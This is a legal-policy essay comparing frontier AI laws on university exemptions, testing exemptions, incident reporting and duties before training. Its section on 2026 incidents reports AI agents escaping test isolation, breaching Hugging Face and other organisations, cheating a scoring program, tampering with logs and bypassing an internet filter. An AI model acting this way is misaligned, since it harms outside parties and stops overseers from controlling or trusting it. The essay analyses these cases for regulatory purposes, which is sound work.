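The first example is a private university in Manhattan with several billion dollars in annual revenue, mostly from its hospitals and tuition fees. New York exempts its academic research. In California, its hospital income and fees would make it a large frontier developer as soon as it started training a frontier model, and it would need a safety framework, as OpenAI does. A technical institute with $300 million in revenue could train an identical model and need only the shorter report. The FRONTIER Act would put both in its lowest tier unless their spending on AI was very large. The size of the university makes no difference under the EU's rule.

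When a university runs a joint project with a company, it may be unclear who trained the model. New York's exemption applies to the university, so a company whose engineers run the training is a frontier developer even if professors designed the experiment. The case is harder if the university runs the training and the company only pays for the chips. The company could then say that it trained nothing, and the university that it was doing academic research. New York's best reply would be that a project designed to give its sponsor a product is to that extent not academic. In Europe, the sponsor's commercial aim would probably defeat the claim that research was the sole purpose. Under the Commission's guidelines, the model's provider would then usually be the consortium's coordinator, who could well be the university.

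New York's amendment removed a rule that could have covered a professor who leaves to found a company around a university's model. Under the signed Act, a person who acquired full intellectual property rights in a frontier model became its large developer, provided the seller kept none of those rights. The rule was already easy to avoid, because universities commonly license their inventions to new companies and keep the ownership. Under the amended Act, a spin-off that takes over a finished model and fine-tunes it lightly has not itself used enough computing to be a frontier developer, so on the most natural reading it has no duties.

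The university might still have duties. Licensing a model for money is hard to call academic research, and giving it to a company to use counts as deployment, so New York could argue that the university must publish a report on the model and, given its revenue, a safety framework. The duties would then fall on the university even though it no longer runs the model. Restoring the buyer's rule and extending it to exclusive licences would shift them to the company that runs it.

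New York's exemption covers a non-profit laboratory only if it is also an accredited college. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle publishes its models with their training data and code, which makes it more open than many university groups. If it trained a frontier model that New Yorkers could use, it would still have to comply. Its donations could make it a large developer, because American charities report gifts and grants as revenue, while start-ups do not count money from investors. The rule is harsh on such laboratories, but exempting every charity could exempt a future major developer, since OpenAI began as a non-profit research laboratory in 2015.

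In New York, a university that publishes its model's weights can fairly argue that its exemption covers the release, because publication is a normal part of academic research. This is so even though companies and criminals can then download the model as easily as other scientists. The exemption in Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act is narrower. If the licence allows commercial use, the university would struggle to argue that the model serves only research.

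Apertus is a real example on a smaller scale. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released the open model with the Swiss national supercomputing centre in September 2025. It has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training it took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, a sixteenth of the American threshold. Its developers allowed commercial use and said they had taken the EU AI Act's transparency obligations into account, so they did not simply treat it as an exempt research project.

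### What academics objected to in SB 1047

SB 1047 had no exemption for universities, and some of its best-known opponents were academics. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who created the ImageNet collection of labelled images, wrote in *Fortune* in August 2024 that the bill would badly damage academic AI. She was mainly concerned about academics' access to models built by others. She argued that developers would publish fewer models if they were responsible for what other people did with them, and that the bill's shutdown requirement would make people reluctant to build on an open model that its developer might switch off. Li noted that students and researchers already had far less data and computing power than the large companies, and she wanted more public investment.

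In an open letter the same month, University of California faculty and students also warned that the bill would discourage companies from publishing weights that academics needed. They doubted that anyone could yet scientifically forecast a model's catastrophic risk.

Academics disagreed about the bill. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have all held university posts in AI, supported it in a joint letter with the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig. They regarded the bill as the bare minimum.

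The most common reply to the critics was that no university trained models costing more than $100 million, so the bill would not have regulated academic work. The University of California might have been outside the bill even if it had trained such a model, because SB 1047, like the RAISE Act, defined a "person" as a nongovernmental body. But neither the absence of university models above the threshold nor an exemption for universities would have resolved the concern about borrowed models, because the duties that worried Li would still have applied to the companies whose weights her students used.

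Supporters had better answers to Li's actual complaint. By the time she wrote, legislators had limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, so a company would not have had to disable a model that a university had downloaded. The largest open model at the time, Meta's Llama 3.1, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train and would also have been exempt. The bill could have affected only later, larger models. Li's prediction that companies would publish less was plausible for those models, but how much academics would have lost depends on how often they need the very largest ones.

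After the veto, Newsom chose Li to co-lead the expert group whose principles shaped SB 53. That law dropped the shutdown requirement and the duty of care for every developer, so California addressed much of the academics' complaint without exempting universities.

### How much computing universities have

Universities have bought larger machines since 2024, but most academics still work with very little computing power. When Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions in 2024, most could use between one and eight chips at a time.

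The table gives the size of four academic machines and the time each would need to perform 10^26 operations. It assumes 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip, with every chip working on one model without interruption.

| Machine | Chips | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Empire AI's first machine, New York | 96 | About 80 years |
| Princeton's language-model cluster, as announced in 2024 | 300 | About 26 years |
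| Isambard-AI, University of Bristol | 5,448 | About a year and a half |
| Alps, Swiss national supercomputing centre | 10,752 | About nine months |

The first two rows support the claim that universities cannot train at this scale. Empire AI has since added faster equipment, but not nearly enough to change this. The other two machines are national facilities that serve scientists in many fields, and no director could give one to a single project for a year without strong protest. Still, nine months is far shorter than 26 years, and a government that wanted a public frontier model could produce one on a machine of this kind, particularly with newer chips.

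Almost nobody can use New York's exemption today, so it reduces safety very little and protects very little research. Both effects will grow if chips become cheaper or if states keep building shared computing centres. New York exempts Empire AI by name, so the law does not cover the body in the state most likely to give academics enough computing to use the exemption.

### Whether research should be exempt

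Small budgets are a weak reason to exempt universities from any law with a high compute threshold, because an institution that can spend about $139 million on one training run can also afford to write a safety plan. A university might get its computing free from a sponsor and have few staff to deal with regulators. That would justify simpler requirements, which the state laws already set for smaller developers, rather than an exemption.

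Freedom of inquiry is a better argument for an exemption, but its strength depends on the duty. A duty to publish a report when a model is released hardly affects what a scientist may study. SB 1047's duties would have begun before training, and a cautious university lawyer might have delayed an experiment for months over whether its precautions were reasonable. The FRONTIER Act's suspension orders would interfere with research more directly. The case for an exemption is therefore strongest when the duties are strict. Those duties also do the most to prevent harm, so exempting universities from them would reduce safety more.

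Academic research on frontier models has a public benefit that company research often lacks, because a university with its own model could publish embarrassing results without asking a company's permission. An exemption would help only if the legal duties were stopping universities from building such models, and judging by the table, the obstacle seems to be a lack of chips.

The argument against an exemption is that a model that can help someone make a nerve agent is equally dangerous whoever trained it. Universities may also be worse than companies at keeping it secure, since they have open buildings, students who leave every few years and a tradition of sharing results. American law does not exempt universities from rules on more familiar dangers. For example, a university that keeps Ebola virus must register with the federal government and accept inspections, as a company must.

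The AI Alliance, a group of technology companies and universities that campaigned against the RAISE Act, made the same criticism of New York's exemption, saying it ignored the dangers of models made by academics. According to The Verge's *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, the group's members include New York University and Cornell, both covered by the exemption. Their membership does not prove that either agreed with the campaign.

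The group also argued that the uneven burden might lead company laboratories to leave New York or stop working with its universities. *AI Research and Investment Face Regulatory Headwinds if RAISE Act Becomes Law*, an op-ed in amNewYork, likewise warned of disruption to such partnerships. But moving a laboratory to New Jersey would not change a company's duties as long as New Yorkers could use its model, and neither would ending a joint project with Cornell.

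The safety case against a complete exemption is stronger than the academic case for one, at least while the duties are mostly paperwork. A narrower exemption could spare universities registration, fees and a published safety plan while they use a model only for their own research, but still require them to protect the weights and report serious incidents. It would end when the university released the model or licensed it to a company. New York's RAISE Act, by contrast, would probably not require an exempt university to tell the state if thieves copied the weights of its research model and people were injured as a result.

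## Exemptions for testing, evaluation and internal work

Apart from any exemption for universities or science, most frontier AI laws place fewer duties on a developer while it trains or tests a model than after it releases the model. The duties for using a model inside the company fall somewhere in between.

### How the laws word the exemptions

Some texts attach their main duties to "deploying" a model and define that word narrowly. Others exclude testing or development directly.

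| Text | What it leaves out | What still applies inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Use "exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of the model, from the pre-use assessment and the ban on unreasonable risk | Security, shutdown ability, a safety protocol and reasonable care, all from before training; incident reports within 72 hours |
| SB 53 | In-house use, and access for others "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model", from the definition of "deploy" | A framework that covers internal use; regular summaries of risk assessments; incident reports within 15 days |
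| RAISE Act as signed | Training, developing or evaluating "the frontier model or other frontier models", from the definition of "deploy" | All the Act's duties for any other in-house use; incident reports within 72 hours |
| RAISE Act as amended | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53, with incident reports within 72 hours |
| FRONTIER Act | Same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53, with a broader list of incidents to report within 72 hours |
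| EU AI Act, Article 2(8) | Research, testing and development "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service" | Other EU law |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" | The ability to shut down systems that the company also offers to others |

The exemption in the California Legislature's text of SB 1047 was narrow. A developer whose engineers also used an unreleased model to write ordinary software would have lost the exemption, because the model was no longer used "exclusively" for training or evaluation. The Attorney General could have relied on the word "reasonable" to argue that a badly isolated test did not qualify. The exemption also covered only evaluation of the model itself, so using one unreleased model to test another would not have been exempt. The RAISE Act as signed was more permissive on this last point.

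The AI Alliance complained that the signed version had no exception for research and development or for internal use. The signed version did lack an exception for internal use, but the New York State Senate's definition of "deploy" excluded training, development and evaluation.

SB 53's "primary purpose" standard is easier to meet than SB 1047's "exclusively". Suppose a developer gives a bank early access to a model for three months. The bank reports the faults it finds, and also uses the model to check real transactions for fraud. The developer could say it shared the model mainly for evaluation, even if the bank mainly wanted the fraud checks. SB 53 does not specify whose purpose counts. If the developer's purpose counts, the developer can delay its public report on the model until the trial ends.

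SB 53 regulates internal use mostly through a large developer's own framework. According to AGORA's copy of the law, the framework must address the risk that a model gets around oversight during internal use, and describe how the developer reviews its safeguards before using a model "extensively" in-house. The law defines neither "internal use" nor "extensively", so a developer could argue that testing a model doesn't count as internal use.

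Every three months, the developer must also send the state a confidential summary of "any assessment" of the risk from internal use. A developer that made no assessment would have nothing to send, though it might be breaking its own framework. California lets the developer choose a different reasonable schedule, while New York and the FRONTIER Act allow one only if the regulator agrees.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) adds a duty that applies during development. A large developer must file a statement of its owners and contacts before developing a frontier model in the state. The penalty is $1,000 a day, so the duty is more a registration requirement than a safety check.

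The U.S. House of Representatives' text of the FRONTIER Act goes further: it requires a large developer to use its risk assessments to decide whether to use a model internally at all, not just whether to use it extensively. The largest developers must also have a government-licensed private body assess how well they control the risk from internal use.

The EU's exclusion is the broadest, but it ends when the developer places the model on the market. It also does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment. An accidental escape fits that definition poorly, because the developer meant to keep the test inside a simulation. Recital 97 also exempts a company from the duties for general-purpose models if it uses its own model only for internal processes that are not essential to a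 product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to assess risk during development too, which partly fills the gap these exemptions leave.

### Tests and training runs that reached outside systems

In July 2026, OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations of several models with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models got around the controls isolating them from the internet. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. A research model that OpenAI used only internally was mainly responsible. According to OpenAI's statement in CFO Dive, Hugging Face's own security team detected and stopped the activity on its systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning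 signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the agents (models working on their own with software tools) also reached other third parties' environments.

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In a summary of their findings, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board, though each was supposedly confined to its own test environment. Within four hours, the agents had worked out a general way of cheating on the test. They then spent days trying to trick the program that scored them, and tried to tamper with logs.

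Accounts differ on why the agents entered Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical report told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

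The investigation was only partly independent. The three researchers spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). But OpenAI acknowledged in a report, described in CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, that the behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months before the breach. Axios adds that OpenAI missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. Most of what is known about those months therefore comes from OpenAI.

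Other developers had similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One model published harmful software that ran on 15 systems. Models from Google and Meta reached outside systems in tests run by the security company Irregular.

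In another OpenAI incident, on 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run. The known victims of all these incidents are organisations whose systems the models entered, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reported any injuries.

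### Which laws would have applied

SB 53, the only one of the American texts in force at the time, did not forbid any of the tests. California's Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to $1 million if a company had broken its own framework, so a case against OpenAI would depend on what the company had promised in its framework about containing models during tests.

It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach to the state. SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. Gluck's chart adds "loss of property", which would have made it easier to treat the breach as reportable, but the enacted text does not include those words. The harm was also far too small to count as a catastrophe.

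A developer would still have to report a model that used deception against it to subvert its controls or monitoring, if the deception showed materially greater catastrophic risk. The tampering with logs might qualify, although OpenAI could say that the agents were trying to fool a scoring program, not its monitoring. SB 53 excludes deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but that probably would not help OpenAI, because its evaluation was designed to elicit hacking, not deception. It is harder to say whether cheating on a test showed materially greater catastrophic risk. The coordination among hundreds of agents suggests that it did, but reasonable regulators could disagree.

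Reporting deadlines would also have differed between states. OpenAI publicly identified its models' involvement on 21 July. If the breach was reportable and the reporting period began that day, California's 15-day deadline would have been 5 August. New York's 72-hour deadline would have been 24 July, had its amended law been in force. New York's period begins once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the missed warnings might have started it earlier.

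SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as first signed would have made a report more likely. Both treated two events as reportable incidents if they demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm: a model acting on its own other than at a user's request, and a critical failure of technical controls. Neither law required an injury or exempted tests from incident reporting. Under the FRONTIER Act, any loss of control is reportable, even if no one is hurt.

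The AI Kill Switch Act has the opposite problem. Its definition of a reportable incident excludes red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The U.S. House text defines red-teaming as structured testing in a "controlled environment", so the government could argue that the exclusion no longer applies once a model breaks out of that environment. But the bill also excludes "other structured testing", which it does not define. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* notes that the breach that helped spur the bill may not qualify as a reportable incident.

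The bill's dates may explain this. According to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026), the posted draft was dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. The sponsors cited the breach when they announced the bill on 23 July.

The table shows whether each developer would have had to report its incident, assuming that the models and companies met the size thresholds.

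| Incident | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | Only if the agents deceived OpenAI in a way that showed greater catastrophic risk | Yes, as a loss of control | Probably not, because it began in a structured test |
| Anthropic's three breaches | Probably not, if a faulty setup rather than deception let the models out | Probably, though Anthropic could say the models did what the test asked | Probably not, because they began in structured tests |
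| Google and Meta models in Irregular's tests | Probably not, since deceiving Irregular is not deceiving the developer | Probably, whoever ran the test | Probably not, because they began in structured tests |
| OpenAI's training run, 20 September | Only if the agent got past the filter by deception and this showed greater catastrophic risk | Probably, though the bill does not define "loss of control" | Doubtful: a training run is not a test, but the bill may not cover an unreleased model |

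Under SB 53, a developer does not have to publish a report before sharing a model with Irregular, an outside company, for evaluation.

The EU AI Act would probably not have applied to OpenAI's unreleased research model. But Article 2(8) would not exempt tests of a model already on the European market. If a developer ran the same evaluation the week before release and the week after, only the second run would be subject to the Act.

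If a model damages an organisation's systems during a test, the organisation could still sue the developer for negligence. It could cite the August technical report in which OpenAI (2026) found that its guardrails for publicly released models would have detected the Hugging Face incident as unsafe. A court would then ask why the company did not use these or similar guardrails during the test.

### Outside researchers who test other companies' models

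University groups and independent specialists also test frontier models, often uninvited. The definitions of "deploy" help developers share unreleased models with testers, but they don't protect the testers. Companies' terms of service often forbid attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, so a company could close a researcher's account or sue.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes two commitments by developers. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who test its models in good faith and responsibly disclose what they find. Under a technical safe harbour, it would promise not to suspend their accounts for such work, and it could let universities or non-profits decide who qualifies. The second commitment matters because a company can end a research project by cutting off access, even if it never sues.

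Existing American law offers researchers only partial protection. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. This policy does not stop a company from suing, and testing a chatbot for bias may not count as security research. In 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI researchers from the law against breaking digital locks. It thought the real obstacle was the companies' control over access to their platforms.

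By 2026, researchers still relied mainly on voluntary promises. In January, HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with security researchers, published a standard commitment under which companies treat good-faith AI testing as authorised. Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act contains a safe harbour for outside testers. SB 1047 would have protected some of them in a different way, by banning retaliation against whistleblowers, including contractors and unpaid advisers who assess critical risks. According to Gluck, SB 53 protects employees whose job is to deal with critical safety risks, and the RAISE Act protects no whistleblowers.

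A developer's promise not to sue cannot protect a tester from claims by third parties whose systems the test damages. A statute could, but the victims would then bear the loss from a test they never agreed to. A fairer statutory safe harbour would cover only claims by the company whose model is being tested.

A safe harbour also does not give outsiders access to unreleased models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal for outside investigators to trace misbehaviour to the training that produced it. The investigators would need deep access to the developer's records. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, whereas METR staff had six days at OpenAI.

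### Weighing the need for testing against the risk

Evaluators can find out whether a model can attack a computer network only by letting it try. They often have to remove its refusals first, because a model that declines to answer may still have the skill. If a law required a complete safety assessment before any use, developers could not run the tests the assessment depends on. Any law that restricts the use of dangerous models therefore needs some exemption for evaluation.

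Incident reporting rules need some limits for a similar reason. Red-teamers deliberately provoke models into resisting shutdown or hiding their abilities. Without an exclusion for these tests, a developer would have to report every successful one, and officials would struggle to pick out the serious cases. A developer worried about publicity or penalties might also test less.

Testing can be more dangerous than public release. The models being tested are often the newest, their safeguards may be off, and few outsiders can see what is happening. When containment fails, the harm falls on people who had no part in the test. In an essay for Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal capacity, called it a major warning shot, possibly the last. That is a forecast, and the damage so far has been far below the thresholds in the state laws. Still,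 a small breach can reveal a fault that would matter more in a stronger model.

Developers can measure a model's full abilities and still watch for an escape. A safeguard that makes a model refuse can spoil a test of what it can do, but a monitor that alerts staff when the model contacts an outside system usually does not. OpenAI plans to increase confinement and monitoring of its research systems, which suggests that it considers these measures compatible with its work.

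Legislators could exempt what a model does inside a contained test but not its effects on anyone else's systems. The AI Kill Switch Act's exclusion for red-teaming and other structured testing would then end once a model reaches a system that the tester has no permission to use. California and New York could make the same event reportable without requiring an injury. The FRONTIER Act already omits the injury requirement, but because it does not define "loss of control", developers might have to report a model that briefly disobeyed an instruction inside a sealed test. Making unauthorised access to an outside system the criterion for reporting would avoid most of those reports. That criterion would not cover a model that damaged only its developer's own systems, so attacks on the developer's security controls would need a separate rule.

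## Whether the duty should begin before a model is built

Incident reports reach a regulator only after something has gone wrong, but some proposals would have developers act before they train a large model. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out how the company plans to justify its training runs. In the same month, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of a bill planned by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, proposed halting advanced development until a federal regulator had rules in place.

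The argument for a duty before training depends on these claims:

- a model can do harm before its developer releases it;
- some precautions work only if they are in place when training starts;
- a developer knows enough at that point to act reasonably;
- the cost is proportionate to the harm the precautions might prevent.

How convincing they are depends on what the developer would have to do. A duty to prepare would require it to secure its computers, build a way to stop the training run and decide in advance when to stop it. The developer could do this without predicting much about the model. A duty to predict would require it to forecast what the model will be able to do and show that the forecast justifies training. A duty to obtain permission would prevent it from starting until someone with a veto agreed.

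### Harm before release

Developers now accept that unreleased models can do harm. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Most such behaviour is minor. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* describes a model that, without authorisation, put research data online in order to have a file to cite.

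These 2026 incidents happened during tests or reinforcement learning, when a model can use software tools. During pretraining, the long first stage of training, a model only predicts text and cannot act on anything. The main danger at that stage is that someone steals the weights. The incidents are therefore better evidence for precautions before reinforcement learning than before pretraining.

A developer's duty of care can begin before a victim is able to sue. Negligence law normally requires damage, so nobody has a negligence claim if a careless developer's model never hurts anyone. But after an accident, a court can examine anything the developer did or failed to do beforehand, including decisions it made before training.

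Statutes often require precautions before anyone is hurt. Federal workplace rules, for example, require a chemical plant to analyse its hazards and complete a safety review before it brings highly hazardous chemicals into a new facility. These rules impose a duty to prepare but do not require the plant to get a permit. The comparison with AI development is imperfect because chemical engineers have a long record of accidents to learn from.

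Government guidance may also bring such a duty into negligence law without any new statute. In October 2026, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for training and testing advanced models. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, a developer following them should start or resume a run only if its senior leadership is satisfied with the risk. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* adds that the agencies drew on established procedures for cybersecurity incidents. A plaintiff could cite the practices, like industry custom, as evidence of what a careful developer does.

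### Precautions that have to come first

Once training begins, a model's weights can be stolen, and they become more valuable as training continues. A developer that improves its security later cannot recover a copy that was already taken. It also needs a way to stop a training run in place before the need arises. The team will find it easier to set honest conditions for stopping before it has spent $100 million on the run.

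Some of this work takes weeks or months. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, was training sensitive models on isolated computer clusters, and had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety, security and related work. More than 100 other employees were to follow.

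OpenAI did much of its security work after the July breach. It tightened security in its research environments while a significant number of training and testing jobs were idle, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company acknowledged significant costs and delays. Preparing earlier might have cost less, though OpenAI learned from the breach which defences it needed.

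The best alternative to a duty that begins before training is a series of checkpoints. The developer periodically saves and tests a copy of the model, and stops or adds safeguards if the tests reveal a dangerous ability. Company policies already work somewhat like this. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that they typically call for tests before deployment, during training and after deployment, and set conditions for halting development. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "Critical" level needs safeguards during development whether or not the company plans to release it.

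Checkpoints give the developer evidence about a real model, which no forecast can, but they have to be close enough together to be useful. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the first version of the company's framework, describes a plan to test at least every time effective training compute doubled. Effective compute is the number of operations adjusted for better training methods. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* gives the example of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the user's request, which fully emerged over a fivefold rise in compute. A developer that tested at every doubling would run at least two tests during such a rise, while a developer that tested at every fourfold increase might run only one.

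Even a well-timed test may come too late if the safeguards take months to build. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. On 7 August, the company concluded that its Astra model might have critical cyber abilities, and then extended its strictest monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. Checkpoints can therefore replace much of a duty to predict, but developers still need to prepare safeguards in advance. A team that finds a dangerous ability during a training run can stop the run the same day only if it already has a working means of doing so.

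### What a developer can foresee

Developers can forecast one property of a model, its loss, quite accurately. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives each correct next token during training. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

As computing power increases, loss falls roughly according to the formula L = aC^−b + c, where C is the number of operations. A developer can train several small models, fit a, b and c to their losses, and use the formula to predict the loss of a much larger model. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It also predicted GPT-4's results on a set of programming problems, but said that some abilities were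 still hard to predict.

A smooth fall in loss can produce a sudden rise in a practical skill. Suppose a cyberattack needs ten correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the attack in about 11% of attempts (0.8^10). At 90% per step it succeeds in 35% of attempts, and at 95% in 60%. A small error in forecasting the success rate for each step therefore becomes a large error in forecasting the success rate for the whole attack.

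Research published in 2025 is mixed on how well a model's performance can be predicted. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, by Lourie, Hu and Cho, reviewed existing data on how performance at particular tasks changes with scale. Only 39% of cases closely followed a simple, predictable trend, and apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. Most of the evidence concerned ordinary language tasks in models far smaller than today's largest, so it does not give an error rate for forecasts of hacking or weapons skills.

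Khatri and colleagues had more success with reinforcement learning in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). They fitted a curve to the first half of a run that used 100,000 chip-hours, and it closely predicted the second half. This forecast was made during training, so it helps the case for checkpoints more than the case for predictions before training. The researchers also measured performance on problems similar to the training problems, not on new kinds of task.

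Forecasts for the whole industry can be useful too. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues predicted in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* that the best AI agents would solve 87% of the SWE-bench Verified programming problems by the start of 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached about 81% by then. The forecast was close enough to help a company plan, but it did not cover which company's model would reach that level or what else the model could do.

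Capability trends can change. In 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A forecast based on the older rate would have been too low. Behaviour may be harder to predict than skill. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra that year after finding that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and went further without asking permission, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The company hoped to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning, so it evidently did not think that pretraining had determined how the final model would behave.

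A duty to prepare requires only modest foresight. The law usually requires only that a defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not exactly how the accident would happen. A developer whose last model could help novices create biological threats can foresee that a larger one might do the same. It can prepare for that risk without knowing how well the new model will score on evaluations.

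A duty to predict whether a model will be dangerous is much harder to justify on this evidence, because the developer would have to choose a threshold for danger as well as forecast the model's ability. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) criticised companies for setting numerical thresholds without rigorous justification and pointed out the fundamental limits of red-teaming as a way to measure risk.

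In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed industry-wide thresholds based on perplexity and other evaluations. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before crossing each threshold. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to an essay from eight days earlier by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

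Perplexity has the advantage that a developer can forecast it before training. But OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, which come from its internal code. A regulator could reduce these problems by testing every model on the same secret text and adjusting for differences in how companies divide words into tokens. It would still have to infer a model's danger from how well the model predicts text.

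### What early duties would cost

Critics say paperwork before training slows research and favours established companies. Suppose a secure cluster, a tested shutdown and the documents cost $20 million. That would add 14% to the $139 million computing bill for a run at the 10^26 threshold, but only 2% to the bill for a $1 billion run. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, objected to Amodei's proposals for legislation, arguing that rules for laboratories that can afford large legal teams would let those companies shut out their competitors. He also complained that Amodei had said nothing about how to control the officials who would have the power to stop a company.

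Le Pogam's complaint about officials is strongest against requiring permission, because a regulator with a veto can favour one company over another. A duty to prepare gives officials less discretion. It still imposes a fixed cost, which is hardest on small companies, but few of the companies that can pay for such a large training run are small.

Delay may burden developers more than documentation does. Amodei called six weeks "substantial", because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. On those figures, a six-week delay would use up a tenth to a quarter of the lead over Chinese models. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading is weak evidence, but investors evidently did not think the delay would be ruinous.

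Precautions also have running costs. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used to run the models it monitors. OpenAI says that pausing its most capable models in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and argues that shared standards would stop careful companies from losing ground to careless ones. This is a good reason to prefer a law to voluntary promises, but the argument also serves OpenAI's interests, because it had already paid for many of the precautions its competitors would have to buy.

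A developer can avoid much of the delay by preparing for its next run while it finishes the current one. The fourth claim is therefore reasonable if the duty requires only preparation. It is weaker if the developer also needs a regulator's permission, because the developer cannot control how long the regulator takes.

### How the laws and proposals compare

The table includes the voluntary federal practices and Amodei's suggestions for legislation as well as the texts already in force.

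| Text or proposal | When it applies | Main duty | Who decides whether training may go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, draft of April 2024 | Before initial training | Predict, to gain an exemption; otherwise prepare | The developer |
| SB 1047, final text | Before initial training | Prepare | The developer |
| EU AI Act | Within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the threshold | Notify the Commission | The developer |
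| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Throughout the model's life | Prepare, and assess risk repeatedly | The developer |
| US agencies' practices (voluntary) | Before starting or resuming a run | Prepare | The developer's senior leadership |
| OpenAI's guidelines | Before starting or continuing reinforcement learning | Prepare, and argue that the run is safe enough | OpenAI executives, each with a veto |
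| Amodei's suggestions | Before each training run | Assess the risk | The developer, unless the law blocks the model |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Before any advanced development | Obtain permission | A new federal agency |

The California Legislature's final text of SB 1047 required prediction in one respect. The developer's protocol had to specify precautions that, if they worked, would amount to reasonable care to avoid producing a model with an unreasonable risk. To choose those precautions, the developer needed some idea of what the model might do, but it did not have to certify that prediction or persuade anyone of it before training.

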